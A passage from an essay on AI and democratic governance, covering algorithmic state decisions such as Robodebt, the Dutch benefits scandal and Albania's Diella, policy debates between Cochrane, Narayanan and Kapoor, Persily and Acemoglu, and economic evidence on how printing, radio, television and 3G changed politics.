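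Choosing which kind of unfairness to accept is therefore a decision about values, the kind Schmidt wants to reserve for people in an open process. Here the choice was hidden in a formula that a company kept as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing his score, argued that he could not challenge a formula he was unable to examine. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016. It let judges keep using the scores, provided the scores came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence. It did not require the company to disclose the formula.

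### Robodebt: appeals that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how delegation can go wrong even when people can appeal. From 2015 to 2019 the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the software divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A student who earned 13,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the next six months while out of work, appeared to have earned 500 dollars a fortnight while claiming. The government then expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

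Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed 1.73 billion dollars from about 433,000 people through Robodebt, its automated debt-recovery scheme. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, where a loss could have ended the scheme, and kept sending letters to everyone else. It conceded the legal point only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. Appeals that correct one debt at a time do little to fix a faulty rule unless someone is required to change the rule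 when appeals succeed.

Robodebt calculated averages by simple division, without machine learning. The older research considered such clear, repeatable and simple tasks safe to automate. A modern AI system could have read the payslips and detected that the averages were wrong. But more capable software might just have collected the money faster, because ministers wanted savings and officials had already received legal advice in 2014 that the plan did not comply with the law.

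In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the general election, and he kept his job. An election is a poor way to punish one administrative failure because voters have many other things to consider.

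### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania promised to let AI make something close to final decisions on public contracts. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual minister named Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", as The Express Tribune reported. Rama said the contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, would become completely free of corruption. The promise had obvious appeal in a country where several former ministers were in prison or on trial, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). But the government gave no details of human oversight, and one Facebook user predicted that the stealing would continue and Diella would be blamed for it.

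Legally, the blame would go to Rama. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution allows only natural persons to be ministers, and that the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. So Albania gave its prime minister direct authority over a system meant to take decisions out of politicians' hands, rather than creating an AI office-holder.

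Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's online services portal. Shehu, in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (February 2026), found no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses was then suing the government, saying she had agreed only to the chatbot.

By then prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets. As of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. Still, the case exposes a gap in Rama's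 argument, because even if nobody can bribe an algorithm, somebody could bribe the people who choose its data, write the tender requirements or maintain the software.

Rama has since promised much less. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the new procurement model, technology supports every step but decision-making "will remain human". Diella is to compile each company's file from more than 40 public registers and help with tender specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation. Work on the new electronic system was only about to begin. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported in November 2026 that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella.

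Albania has therefore not tested algocracy, although commentators often cite it as the first example. If the new system works as planned, the main question will be whether officials ever reject its assessments. Once Diella has helped to write the requirements, set the maximum price and assess the bids, the official who signs the contract may have little left to decide.

Rama also offers evidence that ordinary reform can achieve a good deal. By his figures, contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year, before Diella had any documented role in awarding them. The investigation is a reason to treat these figures with caution too, since a rigged tender can be recorded as competitive.

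### AI in American federal agencies

American federal agencies already use AI on a large scale, mostly to advise. The government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, but that total overstates how much agencies have delegated to AI. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, and common uses include summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. Some of the inventory's growth comes from better reporting, and some from NASA, which FedScoop says listed 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260 percent. Even so, agencies are adopting generative AI quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

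Some government uses of AI affect people's rights. The FBI classifies nine of its 50 AI uses, including facial recognition, as "high-impact", according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The Justice Department withholds part of its inventory, so outsiders can't count them all.

A 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office, requires minimum safeguards for high-impact uses of AI, including testing before deployment, staff training and a way to appeal. A use is generally high-impact when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies cannot avoid the label just by having a person approve the output. But OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, says the output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently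 reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it.

The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. Independently reviewing the data on 5,000 job applicants would use up much of the time the software saved, so an agency has a motive to do a quick check and call it a full review.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified AI uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. An agency might reclassify a use to correct an honest mistake or to avoid the safeguards, and the public cannot tell which from the label alone.

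AI advice can be bad even when people review it. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had written an AI tool to select Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The tool processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and listed roughly 1,100 of them as worth $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. The department said its staff reviewed the tool's selections. That review may have caught many errors, but the tool's output had already determined which contracts had to be justified.

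Voters have had little say in whether the federal government uses more AI, because those who wanted less of it had no major party to vote for. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both promoted AI in government.

### Pahlka on accumulated procedure

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America and served as deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, thinks such debates pay too much attention to technology. She argues in *Recoding America* (2023) and in her essay for *The Digitalist Papers* that the biggest limit on government is procedure, which has built up over decades because each rule was added for a reason and few are ever removed.

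Pahlka's best examples come from unemployment insurance during the pandemic. New Jersey's labour commissioner took boxes containing 7,119 pages of active regulations to a legislative hearing. In California, a claims processor who had worked there for 17 years kept telling her team that he was "the new guy". The colleagues who really understood the rules had been there for 25 years or more.

Pahlka also describes a "cascade of rigidity". A general principle in a law becomes a detailed regulation, then an agency policy, and finally a checklist that officials are afraid to depart from, because a missed step gets them into more trouble than a bad result. AI added to such a system would process the 7,119 pages faster without removing any, and might encourage legislators to add more.

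A study that Bullock and his co-authors cite supports her. A tax department adopted a fraud detection system that flagged fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear process for following up the warnings.

Her argument is a problem for anyone who wants AI to govern legitimately, because the usual safeguards add procedures. Schmidt's human review, explanations and appeals would all do so, as the federal requirements already do. If officials treat an impact assessment as one more form to fill in, it slows the service without protecting anyone. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argues that agencies earn legitimacy by doing their jobs well as much as by following procedures. By that standard, a benefits office that takes a year to pay has a weak claim to legitimacy.

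Robodebt suggests a limit to this argument. The government had legal advice against the scheme and tribunal rulings against the debts, and Australians would have been better off if those procedures had stopped it. Governments should cut procedures that mainly protect officials from blame. Procedures that let citizens overturn decisions are worth the burden, and AI makes them more valuable.

San Francisco's city attorney used a Stanford tool to search the municipal code for reports that city departments had to write. It found around 500, and he proposed scrapping or changing more than a third of them. The tool's role was advisory, and elected supervisors, whom voters can remove, kept the power to decide.

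### What the public will accept

Public support for AI decisions depends heavily on how pollsters put the question. In a 2019 poll by Spain's IE University that Tagiew cites, 25 percent of Europeans favoured letting algorithms run their countries. Two years later the same university asked about giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, and 51 percent said yes. The second proposal is milder, and it would also mean fewer human politicians.

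That makes it hard to interpret the 2025 surveys that Schmidt and Sorota cite, in which people expected better decisions from chatbots than from their representatives. The answers may reflect confidence in AI or contempt for politicians. People respond more cautiously when asked about specific uses and safeguards. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2025, about 70 percent saw at least a small role for AI in detecting benefit fraud, but far fewer saw one in deciding how to govern the country. In a British survey published the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about two thirds said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were a procedure for appealing against its decisions.

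In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge European Union budget decisions made by politicians alone, by politicians with advice from AI, or by AI alone. Participants rated the process and results about as highly when AI advised politicians as when politicians decided alone, but they considered decisions by AI alone less legitimate. The study predates ChatGPT, and people who now consult a chatbot every day may answer differently.

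## The argument that institutions will adapt as they have before

The Stanford economist John Cochrane regards AI regulation as the real danger to democracy and wants governments to wait until harms appear and then fix them. Several other writers also expect gradual change but disagree with him about what governments should do in the meantime.

### Cochrane's case for waiting

In "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", his contribution to *The Digitalist Papers*, Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the political effects of a major technology. His examples, quoted in the admiring commentary *Cochrane's Law*, range from movable type and the steam engine to Twitter. He sees no consensus, even in hindsight, on whether the Industrial Revolution advanced democracy or held it back.

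He doubts regulators can do better. He thinks they know too little, and that the industries they regulate often "capture" them and use the rules to keep out competitors. He points to American airlines and trucking, where he thinks deregulation in the 1970s caused none of the harm people had predicted. He prefers rules written after people have some experience with a technology. He argues that a safety regulator in 1910 could not have produced the rule book for the Boeing 737 without ending air travel.

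Cochrane's main fear for democracy is censorship. Chatbots are a means of communication, so a government that controls their answers controls speech. He cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials who urged social media companies to remove posts. The case is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and never decided whether the officials had broken the law.

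He instead proposes competition, the rule of law, and trust in institutions such as the press and universities to find and correct problems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints his conclusion, which ends, "Relax. It's going to be great." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, also argues that the law must not chase technology, partly because of regulatory capture.

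In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced their statement, which Schmidt also signed. Cochrane had not changed his mind. According to Axios (2026), he wrote, "You must be kidding," and added that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine.

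He gave his reasons in a podcast interview, Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*. He said that anyone who wants to regulate should first identify a market failure, and that the signatories had not. He predicted that a regulator with the power to approve chatbots would begin by asking them who really won the 2020 election. He also suggested that AI companies might welcome regulation because a company that has spent $100 billion on a model that will be out of date in six months does not want newcomers building on its ideas.

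The power to approve AI models would indeed be dangerous, because it would pass to whoever won the next election. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the American president fell sharply in 2025, so Congress might do little to prevent abuse. But this weakness is also a problem for Cochrane, because he relies on the same institutions to correct any harm that AI does.

### AI as normal technology

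Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change because organisations take time to adopt new tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they group AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

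They divide technological change into four processes. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, individuals and firms decide to use those products, and use then spreads through society. A breakthrough speeds up only the first. Electricity, their main historical example, barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also meant reorganising the work and hiring differently.

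Mistakes slow the adoption of AI where errors can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, it had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions partly repeated diagnoses that doctors had already made.

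Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then.

Their recent work puts more weight on reform. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who want to fit AI into institutions exactly as they are. In medicine, for example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI discovers drugs faster, so they want to know how to make trials faster and more efficient. They value institutions as a source of stability but think they need "serious reforms".

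Like Cochrane, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring companies to get a licence before they release AI models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that a restriction needs strong justification if it responds to harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In the 1990s the American government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software, a technology that later made online banking possible.

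But Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do far more than Cochrane does. They support safety rules for particular industries, protection for whistleblowers and stronger safety nets, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism. Cochrane blames regulators for destroying nuclear power, while Narayanan and Kapoor blame a public backlash that arose because accidents harmed people living nearby. If the backlash was to blame, good safety rules can help a technology spread.

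Kapoor and Narayanan's plan depends on competent government. They call their approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and it requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies. They admit that the United States is bad at this and, like Pahlka, blame decades of accumulated procedure. They also warn that governments may end up imposing harsher and less effective controls if they do not improve.

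### Persily on panic about AI

The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who co-edited *The Digitalist Papers*, expects people's goals to stay more constant than the pace of change. In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2024), he argues that AI helps good and bad actors pursue "the same goals they have always had". A foreign intelligence service that lacked fluent speakers can now write disinformation in any language. A candidate with little money can make advertisements and compete with a rich incumbent.

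Before the 2024 American election, Persily wrote that the panic over AI-generated images was a bigger problem for democracy than the images themselves. Afterwards, on the Stanford podcast The Future of Everything, he said the fakes had had surprisingly little impact and that he worried more about politicians who call the truth fake. Donald Trump did so in August 2024, when he falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Michigan airport. A voter who has heard many warnings about fake images is more likely to believe such a claim.

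That is a good reason to be careful about how officials and journalists warn the public, but it does not show that AI will leave politics much as it was. If AI lets a secret police force that once read a thousand letters a day read every message in the country, the force's goal may be the same, but citizens would live under a very different government. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, also doubts that AI will soon influence election results much, but fears a steady loss of trust in institutions.

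### What follows if nobody can predict the effects

Cochrane quotes the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that disrupting complex societies can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Cochrane agrees, and concludes that governments cannot do anything about them. That does not follow, because people can take precautions against events they cannot predict, as a family does by installing a smoke alarm.

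Cochrane himself predicts that AI will be great and that regulation will bring censorship. If historians cannot agree whether the Industrial Revolution helped democracy, he cannot support these predictions by extrapolating from a long record of institutions correcting political damage.

A more useful question is which mistakes a country can undo. Waiting to regulate works well when harm is easy to see and fix, as with a badly designed aircraft. It works badly if a government uses AI surveillance to cripple the opposition, because by the time the harm is obvious, voters may no longer be able to remove the people responsible. Early regulation can do lasting damage too. Cochrane cites Europe's restrictions on genetically modified food, which have lasted a generation and, in his view, never had good evidence behind them.

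His favourite example is weaker. In the early 1400s China had larger ships than any in Europe, but its emperors stopped their voyages, which he attributes to fear of the merchants' growing power. Those fleets belonged to the emperor, so stopping them was closer to cancelling a government programme than to regulating a private business. The dynasty's bans on private sea trade fit his argument better.

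Some measures make sense whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor count whistleblower protection and support for a free press among them. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* proposes another, which is to build the ability to respond quickly to AI's effects without trying to steer AI in advance. Cochrane's essay gives little reason to oppose such measures, since they neither restrict what companies can release nor give officials control over speech.

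### How industrial societies adapted

Cochrane says that institutions will adapt "as we always have". In the Cato Institute interview, he acknowledged that skilled British weavers lost wages to automated looms, but said that many more people found factory jobs and everybody got cheap clothes. But the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent, so many weavers must have died before wages caught up.

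Political change was slower still. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, but it did not create factory inspectors until 1833, give many urban working men the vote until 1867, or let women vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

Britain was one of the peaceful cases. Revolutions broke out across Europe in 1848 and in Russia in 1917, and two world wars followed the spread of industry. Industrialisation was only one cause of these events, but Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its harsh conditions helped give rise to socialism and Marxism. Germany industrialised quickly, became a democratic republic after the First World War and lost its liberal order to the Nazis in 1933. The western part regained it only after foreign armies defeated the regime. Cochrane acknowledges that printing helped bring about the Reformation, which came with a century of terrible wars. The claim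 that we will adapt "as we always have" therefore rests mainly on the countries whose institutions survived.

Competition was also only part of the remedy, since governments eventually regulated the steam engine. Boiler explosions killed more than 2,000 people on American steamboats before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories as industries in which companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Similarly, Congress began regulating aviation in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and today the regulator must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Cochrane is right that this regulator needed experience, but it ended up with the kind of approval power he opposes for AI.

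People also had to demand these changes. Workers could strike, and rulers needed them in factories and armies. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* warns against assuming that institutions from industrial society will work the same way if AI changes who holds economic and coercive power.

Even a government that wants to respond must know what its citizens are complaining about. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) treats government as a loop in which institutions take in information from the public, process it and respond. AI could disrupt the loop by flooding agencies with material or by making their decisions impossible to audit. If a planning office receives a million machine-written comments about a new road, it may miss the 300 from people who live beside the road.

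### Acemoglu's case for steering AI

In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), Acemoglu argues that liberal democracy was in trouble before AI arrived because it had stopped delivering shared prosperity, its main promise. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his argument. As industrial economies became postindustrial, educated people took over the centre-left and drifted apart from less educated workers in income and values. Much of the working class then moved to the right.

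The book calls for "pro-worker AI", meaning tools that make workers more effective instead of replacing them. It also recommends more redistribution, limits on the dominance of large technology companies, a stronger voice for workers and a review of how the state taxes wages and capital gains. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50 to 70 percent of people became jobless and felt dispensable.

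Poland's economy had grown every year for more than two decades when its government began to undermine the courts in 2015, so prosperity cannot be the whole explanation. But Acemoglu's argument does not require it to be, because mass unemployment could threaten a liberal order even if other things can too.

Acemoglu does not predict that this will happen soon. He told Lichtenberg that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the* reports that he signed the July statement while doubting that AI would move so fast. He and Cochrane therefore differ less about the speed of change than about whether governments should influence its direction. In a post that Axios quotes, Acemoglu wrote that the industry's pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

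Cochrane replies by asking who would do the steering. He thinks officials would mostly protect existing jobs and companies, as they do when they defend taxi drivers against Uber. He also considers taking decisions away from technology entrepreneurs a radical attack on property rights and the rule of law. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of mass joblessness differently. They expect more and more people to have jobs telling AI systems what to do and supervising the results, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

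Cochrane's objection is persuasive against a committee of experts that decides which AI products are good for society, but less so against tax reform. An American employer pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on the software that replaces the clerk, so the government already influences the choice between them. An elected legislature could remove that difference in tax without approving or banning any AI model.

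Acemoglu's own account of liberalism also favours legislation over expert control. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu praises the Irish campaigns on abortion rights because they came from ordinary citizens and changed many people's minds. An AI policy imposed by experts would be hard to reconcile with that example.

### Evidence against gradual change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the pace. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits on which the gradual view depends. The economist Anton Korinek, who helped organise the July statement and is on leave at Anthropic, says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give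 them only a few years.

AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 show that its abilities are improving very fast. These discoveries do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for sudden advances in methods and claim only that the effects on society come later. But because their theory is compatible with any advance in AI, it needs to be tested in other ways.

One open question is whether AI can do AI research without human direction. Kapoor and colleagues are testing this, and reported in November 2026 that expert reviewers had "unambiguously" rejected papers written by AI agents. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and more open-ended tasks. Their case would be much weaker if agents began to produce research that experts accepted and AI companies used to build better models.

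Jobs provide another test of this argument. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement of workers, but the employment gap for young workers that it links to AI had widened to 19 percent. Software development has changed faster than the electricity example suggests, since AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies about four years after ChatGPT's release. Programming may be unusual, because computers can test code automatically and programmers like new tools. If accounting, law and office administration changed as much within two or three years, programming could no longer be treated as an exception.

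For democracy, the most important evidence would come from governments. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that organisations test AI on less important tasks before trusting it with serious ones. But the cost-cutting team that used an AI tool to select Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation relied on it even though it did not read whole contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that attackers can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption, and a ruler willing to ignore procedure may not need that process either.

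Gradualism would be hard to defend if, within a year or two, several governments let AI decide most benefit claims or tax audits without independent review and dismissed the staff who could take the work back.

Some of the two camps' proposals would help whichever camp is right. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written by members of both camps, supports independent audits, openness from developers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

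## What earlier communication technologies did to political systems

Cochrane and his critics argue mostly from steam engines, electricity and aircraft. Printing, broadcasting and the internet resemble chatbots more closely, because they change what people know and whom they believe. Economists have studied the political effects of these earlier media by comparing places that got a technology early with similar places that got it late or not at all.

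### Does technology decide the regime?

Countries with the same communication technology can have very different governments. South Koreans and Chinese use much the same phones, but only South Koreans can vote their government out. This counts against technological determinism, the view that a society's technology decides its political order. Karl Marx came close to that view in 1847, when he wrote that the hand mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam mill one with the industrial capitalist. Some observers thought of the internet in a similar way around the time of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, and called it a "liberation technology".

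A more modest claim is that a technology makes some political outcomes more likely. Television, for example, might help candidates who look good on screen without guaranteeing that they win. A single exception does not refute this claim, because it is about averages.

Another possibility is that the effect depends on who controls the technology. A radio transmitter reaches the same homes whether a democratic government or a dictator writes the news. If control matters, the political effect should change when control changes hands, even if the equipment and audience stay the same. The technology could still shift the odds by favouring whoever controls it.

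The difference matters for Schmidt's claim that people choose how to use AI, which would be empty if technology decided the regime.

Control over a communication technology can begin with its design. The critic Raymond Williams argued in *Television* (1974) that the aims of states and companies gave broadcasting its form, with a few senders and millions of people who could only receive. Early amateurs had used radio to talk to one another. But some technologies allow less choice in how they are organized. The political theorist Langdon Winner pointed out in 1980 that an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command in any country that owns one.

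### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and over the next 50 years the price of books fell by two thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) compares the later growth of 205 cities that had a press by 1500 with that of similar cities without one.

To rule out the possibility that printers chose cities that were about to prosper, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrument. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to print, and the craft spread outwards as they and their assistants moved away. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with its prospects. Cities near Mainz had not grown significantly faster before printing, and Dittmar found no significant effect when he used distance from London, Paris or Venice instead.

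The populations of cities with early presses grew by at least 20 percentage points more than those of similar cities between 1500 and 1600, and by as much as 78 points more according to the estimate that uses distance from Mainz. Dittmar treats this growth as a sign of prosperity, but a city's population can grow without any change in who governs it.

The Reformation provides more direct evidence about politics, because it broke the Catholic Church's religious monopoly and strengthened many city councils against the Church. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) used the same instrument and estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. Martin Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, as printers in many cities published their own editions.

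Historians have argued for centuries about the link between printing and the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in their classic history of the printed book, called it "ridiculous" to think of the Reformation as the child of the press. Rubin's figures do not show that the press created the Reformation either. Cologne was one of Germany's first printing centres but rejected the Reformation. The Church was among the printers' best early customers, and its orders included the indulgences that Luther attacked. East Asia had known printing for centuries without a comparable revolt.

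Rubin's instrument is also less convincing for religion than for city growth. Many self-governing cities lay in the same part of Europe as Mainz, and 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Their independence may have mattered as much as their presses in leading them to accept it. Rubin controls for many differences between cities, but it is hard to measure how free a city council felt to defy a bishop in 1525.

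The estimated effect of an early press fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600. Rubin suggests that politics and the later spread of printing had become more important by then. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let German princes, rather than their subjects, choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands.

The political effects of the printing press also depended on how much printers competed. In *New media and competition*, the economists Dittmar and Seabold find that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several firms were competing just before Luther's protest. Because the number of firms might itself reflect a city's openness to new ideas, they also used the deaths of printers, which changed the amount of competition by chance. In an LSE article about the research, they write that one additional firm lowered a city's book prices by 25 percent and that rivalry pushed printers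 to offer something different. Cities with more competition were also more likely to pass laws that committed them to public education and welfare.

Printing did not produce democracy, and some of its effects led to war. Dittmar suggests that religious conflict, which printed propaganda helped spread, may have offset some of printing's economic benefits. The output of German presses fell by about 80 percent during the Thirty Years War, which began in 1618.

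### Radio and television

In Germany, control of radio changed abruptly while the transmitters stayed where they were. Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova, Veronica Santarosa and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya used this change in a 2015 study that compared places with better and worse reception, which depended partly on terrain and distance to a transmitter.

Around 1930 the democratic government of the Weimar Republic introduced political news that favoured its own side. Support for the Nazis then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to broadcast Nazi propaganda. By the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could still compete, radio was helping the Nazis. Later broadcasts helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities.

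This is strong evidence that control matters, but control was not enough by itself. Nazi propaganda worked best where antisemitism had a long history, and it backfired where there had been little of it. Hitler's opponents had the advantage on the radio during his rise, but that did not stop him from becoming chancellor.

Radio could also make elected politicians more attentive. In a 2004 study of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, David Strömberg found that American counties with more radio listeners received more relief money. Voters who hear what a governor has done can reward or punish him for it.

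During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and part of the country could not receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya estimated in 2011 that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. The state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001, so Russians still had television but no longer had the independent channel that had made it politically important.

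American television had a large political effect that no ruler had planned. The economist Matthew Gentzkow estimated in 2006 that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in voter turnout since the 1950s. Viewers read fewer newspapers and knew less about politics because television usually offered something more entertaining. Control therefore explains only part of a medium's effect, since its owners may only want an audience and its viewers may only want entertainment.

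### Mobile internet

The broadest study of a newer medium covers 3G, the first mobile network that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combines coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. It tests whether confidence in government changed more in regions where 3G spread quickly than in those where it spread slowly.

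In an average region, the network reached another 39 percent of the population during the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. The share of people who thought government corruption was widespread rose by 1.4 points, from 77 percent.

Phone companies do not build networks at random, so the three economists checked whether something other than 3G could explain the fall in confidence in government. The older 2G network, which carried calls and texts but barely any internet, did not reduce confidence. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whose work they can see without a phone. Frequent lightning damages equipment and delays construction, especially in poorer countries, so the economists used it as an instrument for 3G expansion and again found a fall in approval.

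In countries that censored the internet, 3G still brought more people online, but their opinion of the government did not fall. Opinion fell most where the state controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone. So people probably turned against their governments because of what they read and watched online.

Approval of government rose with 3G access in the eight least corrupt countries, which included Denmark, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Citizens there may have learned that their government was better than they had thought, or at least better than those elsewhere. The result is somewhat fragile, since adding the United States, which ranked 14th, reduces the group's effect to zero.

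3G also brought people's opinions closer to the facts. Guriev and colleagues measured corruption with an index of incidents based on analysts' reports. In regions with full 3G coverage, a typical rise in the index was associated with a fall of 2.9 percentage points in the share of people who thought their government was clean. In regions without 3G, the fall was 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. A drop in trust can therefore be a sign that democracy is working better, because voters need to know about corruption before they can punish it.

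The results of European elections are harder to interpret so favourably. Across 102 elections in 33 countries, the spread of 3G in an average region reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning that their governments were corrupt, a well-run Green party should have gained votes too. The researchers acknowledge that better information cannot fully explain the result, and they had no data to test how much false stories contributed.

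The internet's political effect also changed over time, though the cables changed little. Research on Germany, Britain and Italy found that early broadband reduced turnout by distracting people with entertainment, much as television had in America. After social media arrived, broadband helped the populist Five Star Movement in Italy. In Russia, the social network VK increased both protests and support for the regime, so asking only whether it was good or bad for the Kremlin would be misleading.

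In Tunisia, phone video helped bring down an authoritarian president, but phones did not protect the democracy that followed. A street vendor named Abdesslem Trimech set himself on fire in 2010, and no uprising followed, presumably because nobody filmed it. When Mohamed Bouazizi did the same a few months later, phone video of the event spread online, and the protests that followed brought down President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Tunisia became a democracy, but better phones did not stop its elected president, Kais Saied, from suspending parliament and starting to rule by decree in July 2021.

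### Social media

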